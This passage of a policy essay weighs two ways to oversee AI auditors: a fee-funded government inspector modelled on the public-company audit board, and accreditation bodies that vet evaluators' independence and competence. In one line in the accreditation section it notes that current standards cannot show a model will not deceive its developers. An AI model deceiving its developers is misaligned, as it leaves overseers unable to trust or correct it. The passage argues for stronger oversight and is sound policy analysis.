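### A government inspector or an accreditation body

A government inspector of AI auditors, modeled on the board that inspects public companies' auditors, would end the shortage of eligible reviewers because its staff would work for no auditor or laboratory. Congress could empower it to demand files and bar auditors from the work, require it to protect trade secrets, and fund it through compulsory fees.

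Nothing suggests that Congress will create an inspector soon. Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", and the accord created no new regulatory requirements, though its signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. An inspector would have to hire people who understand frontier models, and the laboratories can pay them far more. If the inspector sat inside the executive branch, a President who wanted a laboratory to succeed or fail could pressure the inspector through its budget and appointments. A board funded by its own fees, with members serving fixed terms, would be safer, though the funding cutoff at CIGIE shows that the law would also have to say who may release the money.

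An accreditation body could start without a new regulator. Accreditors check whether testing laboratories and certifiers are competent and impartial, rather than auditing companies themselves, and can withdraw accreditation from those that are not. The United States and Britain already have such bodies for other industries. Because accreditors do not compete with the organisations they assess, they cannot win clients by giving a poor result. The weakness is again a lack of criteria. International standards exist for how an organisation manages AI and for the firms that certify it, but meeting them does not establish that a model will not deceive its developers. An accreditor could assess an evaluator's independence, staff training and test security now, and add technical competence as researchers agree on methods.

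Accreditation would still involve some peer review, because accreditors from different countries evaluate one another under international agreements so that a certificate issued in one country is accepted in others. These accreditors mostly serve separate national markets, so they compete much less than eight AI auditors would for the same few laboratories.
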